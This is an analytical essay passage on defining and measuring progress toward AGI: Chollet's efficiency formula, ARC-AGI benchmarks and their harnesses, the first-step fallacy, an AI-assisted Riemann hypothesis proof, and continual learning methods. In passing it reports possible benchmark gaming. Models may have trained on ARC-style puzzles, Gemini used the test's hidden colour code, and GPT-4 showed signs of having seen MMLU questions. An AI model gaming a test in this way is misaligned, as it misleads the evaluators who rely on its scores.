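The full formula averages this over the different ways the training could go, weights it by how much people value the task, and averages again over all the tasks. Chollet limits the scope to human tasks because he thinks they are the only ones people can meaningfully assess.

Skill is the level the system has to reach. The other three quantities refer to the shortest program that performs at that level. Prior knowledge is the share of this program, from 0 to 1, that the system already contains when it starts. Experience is the relevant information in the practice that the system doesn't yet have, added up over every step. A slow learner may need the same lesson many times, and the lesson counts each time until the system has absorbed it. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that the system can't get from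 its starting state or from the simplest rule that fits its practice. If the test only repeats the practice, the difficulty and the contribution to intelligence are both zero.

Suppose two programs learn a board game and end up equally good, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and each practice game offers information worth 0.09. The bottom of the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 for the first program and 0.1 + 900 = 900.1 for the second, so the first is about 900 times as efficient, although a match between them would show no difference. If half of the slow learner's games had taught it nothing new, those games wouldn't count, and the ratio would be about 450.

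Suppose the developer of the fast program had secretly built in most of the strategy, giving it a prior knowledge of 0.9. At most 0.1 of the solution would be left to work out, which limits the generalisation difficulty to 0.1. The program would still need only ten games, but its score would fall to a fifth or less.

Chollet's formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so it can't be computed exactly either. He offers it as a guide for research and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems right, since a retired judge who learns new software slowly may still reason about a case better than someone who learns it quickly.

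### From puzzles to games

Since measuring prior knowledge is impractical, Chollet designed a test that tries to hold it constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. A typical puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and then a "before" on its own. The solver must work out the rule and draw the missing "after" exactly. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the examples are meant to be the only relevant practice. The rules assume only what developmental psychologists think humans are born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers, simple geometry and other creatures' goals.

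The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the original ARC-AGI puzzles by brute-force search, and language models did badly on them until OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second in November 2026.

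Those scores may partly reflect practice. Models can generate puzzles of the same type, solve them and train on the solutions, millions of times over. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, says the foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours. The model's reasoning still used the puzzles' colour code, referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

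The third version consists of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and a click. Each game uses only some of these actions, and the player gets no explanation of what they do or how to win. In the game code-named cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to recreate a target shown in the top left. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. ARC Prize published 25 games and kept the other 110 private. The private ones are harder and mostly work differently, so training on the public games should help less.

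ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that "Humans score 100%", meaning that at least two people finished every level of each game. ARC Prize tested each game on about ten members of the public, who had one attempt per game in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco, and kept only the games that met this standard. It reports that eight of 11 people finished cd82, but only two of 14 finished bp35. For the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, its figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. A system that finishes every game is therefore doing something that no typical participant did.

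For each level that a system completes, its score is

(h / a)²

where h is the human baseline (the median number of actions among people who completed the level) and a is the number the system used. If people need 10 actions and a machine needs 20, it gets 25% for that level. There is a small, capped bonus for needing fewer actions than people do. Later levels weigh more, so in a five-level game the last one is worth a third of the total and the first only a fifteenth.

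Because of the squaring, very different players can get the same score. A machine that finishes two of the five levels as efficiently as people do gets 20%. A machine that finishes all five but takes a little over twice as many actions as people do also gets 20%, although most people would say that the second machine had learned the game.

### From below 1% to saturation

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by the next two leading models to find out why they did so badly. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen what the turning and dipping keys did by its sixth move, but it never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. In a third game, Opus won the first level by luck with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept the theory, and got stuck on the second level.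 These look like failures to learn, and ARC Prize interpreted them that way.

However, the test setup was partly responsible for the low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the model's poor performance to two features of the test harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems nearly tripled the model's score on the public games, to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

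Claude Opus 5 had just reached 30.2% on the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets that score beside OpenAI's 38.3%, but the two aren't comparable because OpenAI used the public games, where GPT-5.6 scored higher than on the private ones even with the official harness.

The table gives scores on the private games, from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's list shows one score per model and doesn't name the harness. For models with two published scores, the list shows the higher one, from the harness ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter.

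| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and reasoning at its highest setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This efficiency surprised the foundation more than Astra's ability to finish the games. The foundation had expected even a model that could solve them to need far more exploration than a person. Astra kept notes on each game in a compact algebra of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules and the next steps.

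Only a few companies have models at this level. Grok 4.7 from xAI scored 10% in September, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October. But a weaker model can do well with enough help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% in nine hours, using an open model on a single graphics card with no training on the test games. The entry's agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of rules they have confirmed and guesses they have ruled out. Frieder designed the system for this contest, so part of the score reflects Frieder's understanding of the games.

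### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize uses the standard harness, in which a model keeps only its own notes, to compare models from different companies under equal conditions. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, shows how well a model can play with the memory features its maker designed for it. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

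According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts settings that are available to any customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the results state the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. The launch paper gives a good reason for this. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game they hadn't seen, but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's improvement with the adapter held across all 55 private games in the test.

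The adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with people. Someone playing cd82 remembers on the tenth move what she was thinking on the ninth, without having to decide what to write down. The standard harness tests how well a model writes notes for later moves, when it will have forgotten everything else, a useful skill that nobody measured in the human players. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built a maze solver and a model of moving guards for one game. ARC Prize doesn't compare those results directly with people, who had no such tools and not even a notepad.

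### Major progress but not proof

In the spring, as Semafor reported, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress toward AGI. ARC Prize kept to this position after Astra's result. It called the model a "step-function change" in capability and said Astra had passed human parity on the benchmark's measure of efficiency, but it didn't call the model AGI.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because the definition covers every human skill, it is very hard to prove that a system meets it. One bad failure is enough to show that a system falls short, which is why scores below 1% were so informative, but success at 55 games shows only that a system can learn those games and probably others like them. The games also have fixed rules, a definite way to win and no surprises between moves, whereas a new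 employee has to deal with colleagues who change their minds and goals that nobody has spelled out.

A sceptic could object that ARC Prize will always find another test. The foundation describes the gap between AI and humans as a moving target, and Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Adding tests is reasonable as long as each one covers something that people can do and machines can't. But ARC Prize has lost one of its arguments. When it published the human results for ARC-AGI-3, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra has since learned the games in fewer moves than the people in that dataset.

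### What efficiency should count

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report from the foundation, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. The score measures nothing else, so a model can reason for hours between moves, or simulate thousands of possibilities, without penalty. Counting only actions matches Chollet's idea of experience, since only an action brings new information from the game. It is also the right measure where mistakes do serious damage. For example, a robot learning to handle glassware should break as few glasses as possible, however long it thinks.

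An employer might care more about cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. It also estimates that a player's brain used electricity worth 0.067 cents per game, about half a million times less than the price of Astra's attempt, but this isn't a fair comparison of energy use. OpenAI's price also covers chips, staff and profit, while the estimate for the brain excludes even the cost of the player's food. A fair comparison would need Astra's electricity use.

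ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and calls this relationship a key measure of efficiency. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. If efficiency meant correct answers per dollar, this program would probably beat every leading model. But Chollet compares the efficiency only of systems that reach the same level of skill, so his rules don't support that conclusion. Similarly, a student who gets a quarter of the questions right after ten minutes of revision hasn't shown that she learns faster than one who gets them all right after a week.

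### Whether training counts as experience

How systems rank on learning efficiency depends most on whether one counts the data they learned from before the test. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, including the test puzzles but not their answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The leading models score more than twice as high, but they were also trained on a large part of the internet. Vakde leaves large language models out of the comparison and considers the benchmark unsolved as a test of learning from little data.

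Chollet's 2019 paper mostly supports this view. He argues that a good benchmark should require no more practice and training data than a person would need, and that researchers shouldn't use it on systems with much more built-in knowledge than people have. On a strict reading, this means researchers should not have given Astra the test.

The formula is less strict, because it counts only knowledge relevant to the task. Whatever Astra learned about French poetry or tax law counts almost nothing against it when it plays cd82. In the spring, general knowledge even seemed to hurt performance, as when GPT-5.5 mistook an unrelated game for Breakout. Training on games that resemble the test would count heavily. ARC Prize's main defence is to keep the test games private and unlike the public ones, which makes such training less useful but can't rule it out. A developer could invent thousands of small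 games with unexplained rules, and outsiders can't inspect all of a commercial model's training data.

People also start with experience. The players in San Francisco were adults, and many had presumably spent years using video games, phones and lifts with confusing buttons. If their upbringing doesn't count against them, it seems odd to count all of a model's training against it. But no human needs nearly as much text, which is the basis of Bach's objection that an intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the internet.

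The two sides are partly judging different things. Anyone asking whether AI companies have found a learning method as good as the brain's should count the training, and by that standard present methods still look wasteful. A test of how quickly the finished model picks up an unfamiliar task should count only what happens after the model meets the task. ARC-AGI-3 is such a test, and the best models now do better on it than people.

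The score doesn't depend on whether the system retains what it learned after a task ends. Chollet's formalism assumes, for simplicity, that the learner starts every task with a blank state, and a player sees each ARC-AGI-3 game only once.

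## What makes a result a step toward AGI

ARC Prize treated Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 as real progress toward AGI, but not as AGI itself. A claim of progress can be harder to assess than a claim that AGI has been achieved, because "a step toward AGI" can mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "step"

A step toward AGI can mean a higher score on a measure tied to a stated definition of AGI. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten-ability test, up from GPT-4's 27%, which was a step in this sense for anyone who accepts the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. A record on a test unconnected to any definition is not a step in this sense, however hard the test is.

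A result can also remove a hurdle, which is an ability that a given definition of AGI requires and a system lacks. Total scores are a poor guide to whether a result has done this. GPT-5 gained its thirty points without any improvement in long-term memory storage, so that hurdle remained. A model that improved from zero to three points out of ten for storage would add only three points to its total, but the office assistant might then remember when the financial year starts.

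People also call a result a step toward AGI when a method works on tasks it wasn't designed for. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of machine translation research and also worked for code, images and conversation. Such a transfer can matter even while all the scores are still low.

Finally, a result can be a step toward AGI because it speeds up AI research, even if the ability involved is narrow. Software that designed faster chips would count, for example. How much such a result helps depends on what else the research needs. If writing code takes 20 days of a 100-day project, a tool that doubles the speed of coding shortens the project to 90 days, and even a tool that writes code instantly would only shorten it to 80.

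Whether a score or overcoming an obstacle counts as progress toward AGI depends on the definition of AGI. People who disagree about that definition can still agree on whether a method works on other problems or whether research has become faster.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused optimistic AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the charge. The reasoning they objected to goes roughly like this:

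1. A machine has done something that no machine could do before.
2. This improvement lies on the same path as all the others.
3. The path leads to general intelligence.
4. Therefore the machine has brought general intelligence closer.

Even an impressive demonstration is evidence only for the first premise. Dreyfus complained that people who assume the other two come to believe that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared them to someone who thinks the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Mitchell (2021) quotes both men in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* and gives more recent examples. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution", IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3 was described as a "step toward general intelligence".

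Expert systems were an early success that did not lead to general intelligence. In the 1980s, companies wrote down the rules that human specialists seemed to follow and had computers apply them. The systems worked within a narrow domain but failed in new situations. Mitchell explains that the specialists also relied on common sense, which they never wrote down because they didn't notice they were using it. Dreyfus, too, thought common sense was the obstacle that the optimists had overlooked.

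But an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. The monkey comparison is persuasive because we already know that trees can't grow to the moon, but nobody knows whether present methods will similarly fall short of AGI.

Defenders of those methods also have more evidence than a single first step. Deep Blue and Watson were separate projects, and neither led to a system with anything like human breadth. GPT-3 belongs to a series of models, built in broadly the same way, that have improved at mathematics, programming, vision and unfamiliar games within a few years. Mitchell's list of confident forecasts includes Shane Legg's 2008 prediction that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether Legg was right depends on how human level is defined, but his forecast looks much better now than in 2021.

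Steady gains across many tasks are good evidence for the second premise and weaker evidence for the third. GPT-5 improved on seven of the ten abilities but not on the other three, and its gains don't show that those three will improve later.

Some of the gains may also be less general than they look. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a benchmark score can be treated as a sign of wider ability only if the model has not trained on the test data and has learned the concepts the test is meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could fill in missing answer options in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had seen some of the questions. If developers train separately for every popular test, a smooth rise on twenty tests might come from twenty separate efforts.

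Tasks that nobody has used for training, or for choosing between models, would provide better evidence. If successive models kept improving on those as well, the gains would be general. Astra's results on the private ARC-AGI-3 games suggest such gains, although they cover only one type of task. Later changes in abilities that haven't improved, such as memory storage, would also be informative. If memory storage got better as developers enlarged existing models, that would support the idea of a continuous path. If improving it required a new mechanism, Dreyfus would have been right that there was an obstacle, even if researchers got past it quickly.

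### When a solved task stops counting

The opposite mistake is to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is known as the AI effect, popularly summarized as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". According to Musser, the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after every advance, including chess, Go and chatbots, to keep the two apart. Anyone who does this consistently will never see progress, because they stop counting each success as evidence as soon as it happens.

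People sometimes have good reason to change their minds about whether a test measures general intelligence. In a person, skill at chess seems to be a sign of other abilities, such as planning and concentration. Deep Blue played chess well without having those other abilities, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess was a poor test of general intelligence in machines.

A correction of this kind is legitimate when the critic can name a way to pass the test without the ability it was meant to measure. For example, the designers of the Winogrande benchmark wanted questions that required common sense. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that the questions might not require it, since statistical patterns in the wording could be enough to answer them. The case is stronger with evidence that a system took the shortcut. ARC Prize had such evidence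 when Gemini's reasoning used a colour code that nobody had given it. In both cases the critic has to change only the test, not their idea of intelligence.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* goes too far in concluding that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring general intelligence from correct answers. A correct answer can have many causes, but a good set of tests can rule some of them out. For example, a model that has memorised the answers will do badly when the examiner changes the numbers.

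It is different when a critic names no flaw in the test and simply asks for something else, and suspicious if the critic cited the test while machines were failing it. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes similar behaviour in both camps. Optimists equate higher scores with growing intelligence and accuse anyone who dismisses a saturated test of "moving the goalposts". Sceptics present a low score as proof that language models can't acquire the ability at all. When the test becomes saturated, the argument starts again with another one.

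A critic can avoid the suspicion by saying in advance what would be enough. *ARC Prize 2025* does this by saying that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise a task that ordinary people find easy and AI systems struggle with. This rule is demanding because a single odd task would disqualify a system that surpassed people at everything else. Aguilera Briones also points out that the benchmark's makers keep substantial control over its tasks and revisions, which would give them a large say in when the search for new tasks had failed. But the rule is clearer than Goertzel's complaint to Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark. Goertzel may be right, but it is hard to know what result would change his mind.

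People can also lower the standard for AGI. Musser thinks the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the distinction that the field used to defend. OpenAI's newer definition of AGI, which no longer mentions autonomy, is easier to meet than the one in its charter.

### Four achievements

The table applies the four meanings of "step" to some of the best-known achievements in AI.

| Achievement | Higher score under a definition | Hurdle removed | Transfer to other tasks | Faster AI research |
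| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue (1997) | hardly | no | no | no |
| AlphaGo (2016) | hardly | no | yes, for the method | not directly |
| Driverless taxis | if physical work counts | if physical work counts | limited | no |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | little or none | if AGI requires original discoveries | disputed | possibly |

Deep Blue is a clear example of the first-step fallacy. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Deep Blue fulfilled the chess prediction thirty years late, but it could not handle that range of problems. It searched enormous numbers of positions using hardware and rules made for chess, so little of it could be applied to anything else.

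AlphaGo was just as narrow, but its method could be used for more than Go. AlphaGo improved partly by playing against itself, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a similar method to learn chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game. Developers later used reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind both systems, to help train language models to do mathematics and write code. Few people could have been sure in 2016 that this would happen, and it sometimes takes years to find out whether a result was a step toward AGI.

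Mitchell lists predictions of ten million self-driving cars by 2020, and notes that none of the forecasts for that year came true. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so the missed deadlines didn't show that the approach would fail. Because driving is paid work, these taxis are a small step toward AGI under a literal reading of OpenAI's charter. They would also count toward Gubrud's definition, which covers all industrial operations. They don't raise the score that Hendrycks and colleagues use, which has no driving test.

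It is also unclear how well driving software copes with the unexpected. Mitchell told Scienceline, for *From AI to AGI* (2026), about Tesla drivers whose cars kept braking at the same spot on a highway because a billboard there showed a police officer holding a stop sign. These cars had a driver on board, unlike the taxis, but the example shows what transfer would involve. A person knows to ignore such a billboard without having practiced with one.

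### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest of the four to classify. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is in effect the claim that the number of primes up to n is never more than roughly √n away from a simple estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

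The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof itself. Understanding it will take longer. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge first gave the length as more than 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke.)

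A common objection to AI results, that the model may have had access to the answers, doesn't apply here. When OpenAI's o3 answered more than a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, Science News pointed out in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the test data. Nobody could have leaked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Claude, because no accepted proof existed.

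Even so, the proof adds nothing to the score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. If AGI had to make original discoveries, the proof would be a step toward it, but it is unclear how original the proof is. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Williams (2026), who quotes Tao in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it will yield ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

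It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and says that AGI wouldn't have needed him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required a human expert. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge says that he found the right setting for the argument and Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

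Marcus is right that the proof doesn't show that AGI has arrived. Claude's need for a collaborator doesn't rule it out either, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years without an accepted proof. A system that can't solve it alone may still be as capable as any of them.

The main dispute is about whether success in formal mathematics transfers to other work. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory because the proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that is of little use in medicine or business. The comparison is only partly right, because the tools are specialised but Claude is a general language model that people also use for many other jobs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including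 developing better AI.

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that it helped to have answers a computer could check, but they disagree about how much other work has such answers. A researcher can measure whether a change to a model has improved its score, although the experiment may take weeks. There is no such test for whether a contract is the best a lawyer could have negotiated. Williams suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. He also thinks the proof could be an early sign of faster AI research, but says nobody knows. Direct measurements of research speed would be better evidence than any theorem.

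The months before the proof show the danger of both mistakes described above. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, but had found a related result along the way. Inferring that a full proof was near would have been a fallacy. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, not with Claude's. Yet those who dismissed such results did worse. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

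### Questions to ask about a claimed step

Five questions help to work out what a claim of progress toward AGI amounts to.

- Which definition of AGI does the claim rely on? If there isn't one, the result may still be evidence of transfer or of faster research, but nobody can say how much of the distance to AGI it covers.
- Which system produced the result? It could be a model anyone can use, an internal one, a model with a special harness, or a model working with an expert for months.
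- What was new to the system? A private test or an open problem is more informative than questions that have been on the internet for years.
- Which people is it being compared with? Mitchell notes that the human scores on several reading tests typically came from paid online workers. Headlines then announced that computers were better at reading than "humans".
- What else changed? If the model also improved at things its developers weren't working on, the gain is probably general. If only one score rose, the explanation may be more computing power. Science News reports that o3 cost about $30 per ARC-AGI puzzle in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

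## What continual learning is and why neural networks forget

Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills from a stream of experience while keeping the old ones. GPT-5, which scored zero for long-term memory storage, lacks this ability, and so does the office assistant that returns to its January state on Tuesday.

A system can fail at either half of this. A frozen model keeps what it learned in training but learns nothing afterwards, while a network that continues training gains new skills but tends to lose old ones. A system should also replace facts that are no longer true. If the office worker's firm moves the start of its financial year from April to July, the assistant should update that fact and leave everything else unchanged. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) allows for this by defining continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes.

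Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks a system with human-level learning would also have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Transformer quoted Liu in *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026.

### What can stand in for it

None of these definitions specifies where a system has to store what it learns. Many researchers reserve the term for changes to the weights, but a system that gained lasting skills by writing to a file would meet the definition above. The table compares weight updates with the four usual substitutes.

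| Method | What persists | Where | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer context window | the current session | the model's input | the material disappears when the session ends |
| Saved notes | whatever the model or a person wrote down | files outside the model | notes go out of date, or the harness loads the wrong ones |
| Document retrieval | existing documents | a database that the harness searches | the search finds the wrong passage |
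| Periodic retraining | what the developer puts in the training data | the weights | it is slow and expensive, and the model learns nothing in between |
| Continual weight updates | knowledge and skills from recent use | the weights | new training damages old skills, and bad data gets in |

Notes and retrieval have practical advantages over training. *What Is Continual Learning?*, by the monitoring software company Arize, points out that a team can change a prompt in an afternoon and undo the change in minutes. But notes and retrieval are better at supplying facts than skills. For example, a model that can't do accounting won't gain much from retrieving an accounting handbook.

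Periodic retraining does change the weights. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. As AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* explains, developers can also continue from an existing model, but then they have to make sure that each new version keeps the earlier abilities. If a company retrained its model every few hours on what users had just done, it would be hard to say whether this was frequent retraining or continual learning.

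### How a network forgets

Training a neural network on new material damages old skills because the same weights serve many purposes. For example, many weights together produce the answer that most financial years start in January, and they also help produce answers about other things. If a developer trains a network on task A and then on task B, the second round of training changes weights that task A depends on.

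1. Training on A has moved the weights to values that give few errors on A.
2. The developer switches to examples of B and stops showing examples of A.
3. For each weight, the algorithm works out which direction would reduce the errors on B and moves the weight that way. Errors on A play no part in the calculation.
4. Some of these weights matter for A, so A gets worse, and nothing moves them back.

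Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an earlier skill when a network is trained on a new one. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. People forget too, but usually gradually.

A network can forget an old task while learning a new one even when it has plenty of room for both. In a network with only two weights, for example, task A might require the first weight to be 1, whatever the second is, and task B might require the two to add up to 3. If training on A leaves the weights at 1 and 0, training on B then raises both equally, because they have the same effect on the sum, and stops at 2 and 1. The network can now do B but not A, although weights of 1 and 2 would have worked for both.

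Large networks have far more weights than most tasks need, so many different settings of those weights work equally well. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that a good solution to the new task therefore probably exists close to the solution for the old one. The difficulty is getting training to find that solution.

### Replay

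The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing examples of the old task into the training on the new one. In the two-weight network, examples of A move the first weight back toward 1 while examples of B raise the sum, until the weights settle at 1 and 2. AI companies do something similar when they mix old material into the data for an update.

Replay works well but requires keeping the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the amount to store and replay grows with the number of tasks. A company may also have promised customers to delete their data, or may have too much data to keep. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes software at Bosch that predicts when machines need maintenance. The machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all, and the company introduced 25 product configurations over five years. Continual learning methods cut cost-related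 measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This prediction task is narrow, but it shows that the methods already have practical uses outside language models.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted to protect old skills without storing old examples. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), stores two numbers for each weight: its value after the old task and an estimate of how much that task depends on it. Training on the new task B then minimises

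L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where the sum runs over all the weights.

- L_B(θ) is the loss on the new task, a measure of the network's errors with the weights θ.
- θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value after the old task.
- F_i is the importance of weight i to the old task.
- λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. To estimate F_i, researchers take examples of the old task, measure how much a tiny change in the weight would affect the probability of the answer, square the result and average over the examples. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images were enough for a reliable estimate on a standard set of small photographs.

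With a single weight w, suppose the old task works best at w = 1 and the new one at w = 3, and that the loss on the new task is ½(w − 3)². If k is the strength of the penalty, λ times F, the total is

½(w − 3)² + (k/2)(w − 1)²

This is lowest where its slope is zero, so (w − 3) + k(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = (3 + k)/(1 + k). With k = 4 the weight settles at 1.4, close to its old value. With k = 0.1 it settles at about 2.82, and the network has mostly forgotten the old task in learning the new one.

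With only one weight, training can only reach a compromise between the tasks, so the one-weight example doesn't show why EWC is useful. In the two-weight network, task A doesn't depend on the second weight, so EWC doesn't penalize changes to it. Training on B leaves the first weight at 1 and raises the second to 2, which solves both tasks. An equal penalty on both weights would work much worse. With a penalty strength of 4, the weights would stop at about 1.33 and 0.33, making the result for A slightly worse and giving a sum of only 1.67 for B instead of 3.

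Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a fixed way, then with further shuffles. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier versions. An equal penalty on every weight preserved more of the old skill but prevented the network from learning the new version properly. With EWC, the network learned many versions in a row, and its errors increased only modestly.

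They then tried Atari video games. Each experiment used ten games, drawn from 19 that a network could learn to play at human level when trained on one game alone. A single network trained on one game for a long time, then another, sometimes returning to earlier ones. Its score on each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, but its total was still lower than that of ten networks trained separately, which should have been about 10 because each game could be learned at human level.

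Other features of the system helped. The network had about four times as many weights as the usual one for these games, including a few reserved for each game. The system replayed recent experience from each game and had a separate component to recognise which game it was playing. The penalty for a game applied only after 20 million frames of play.

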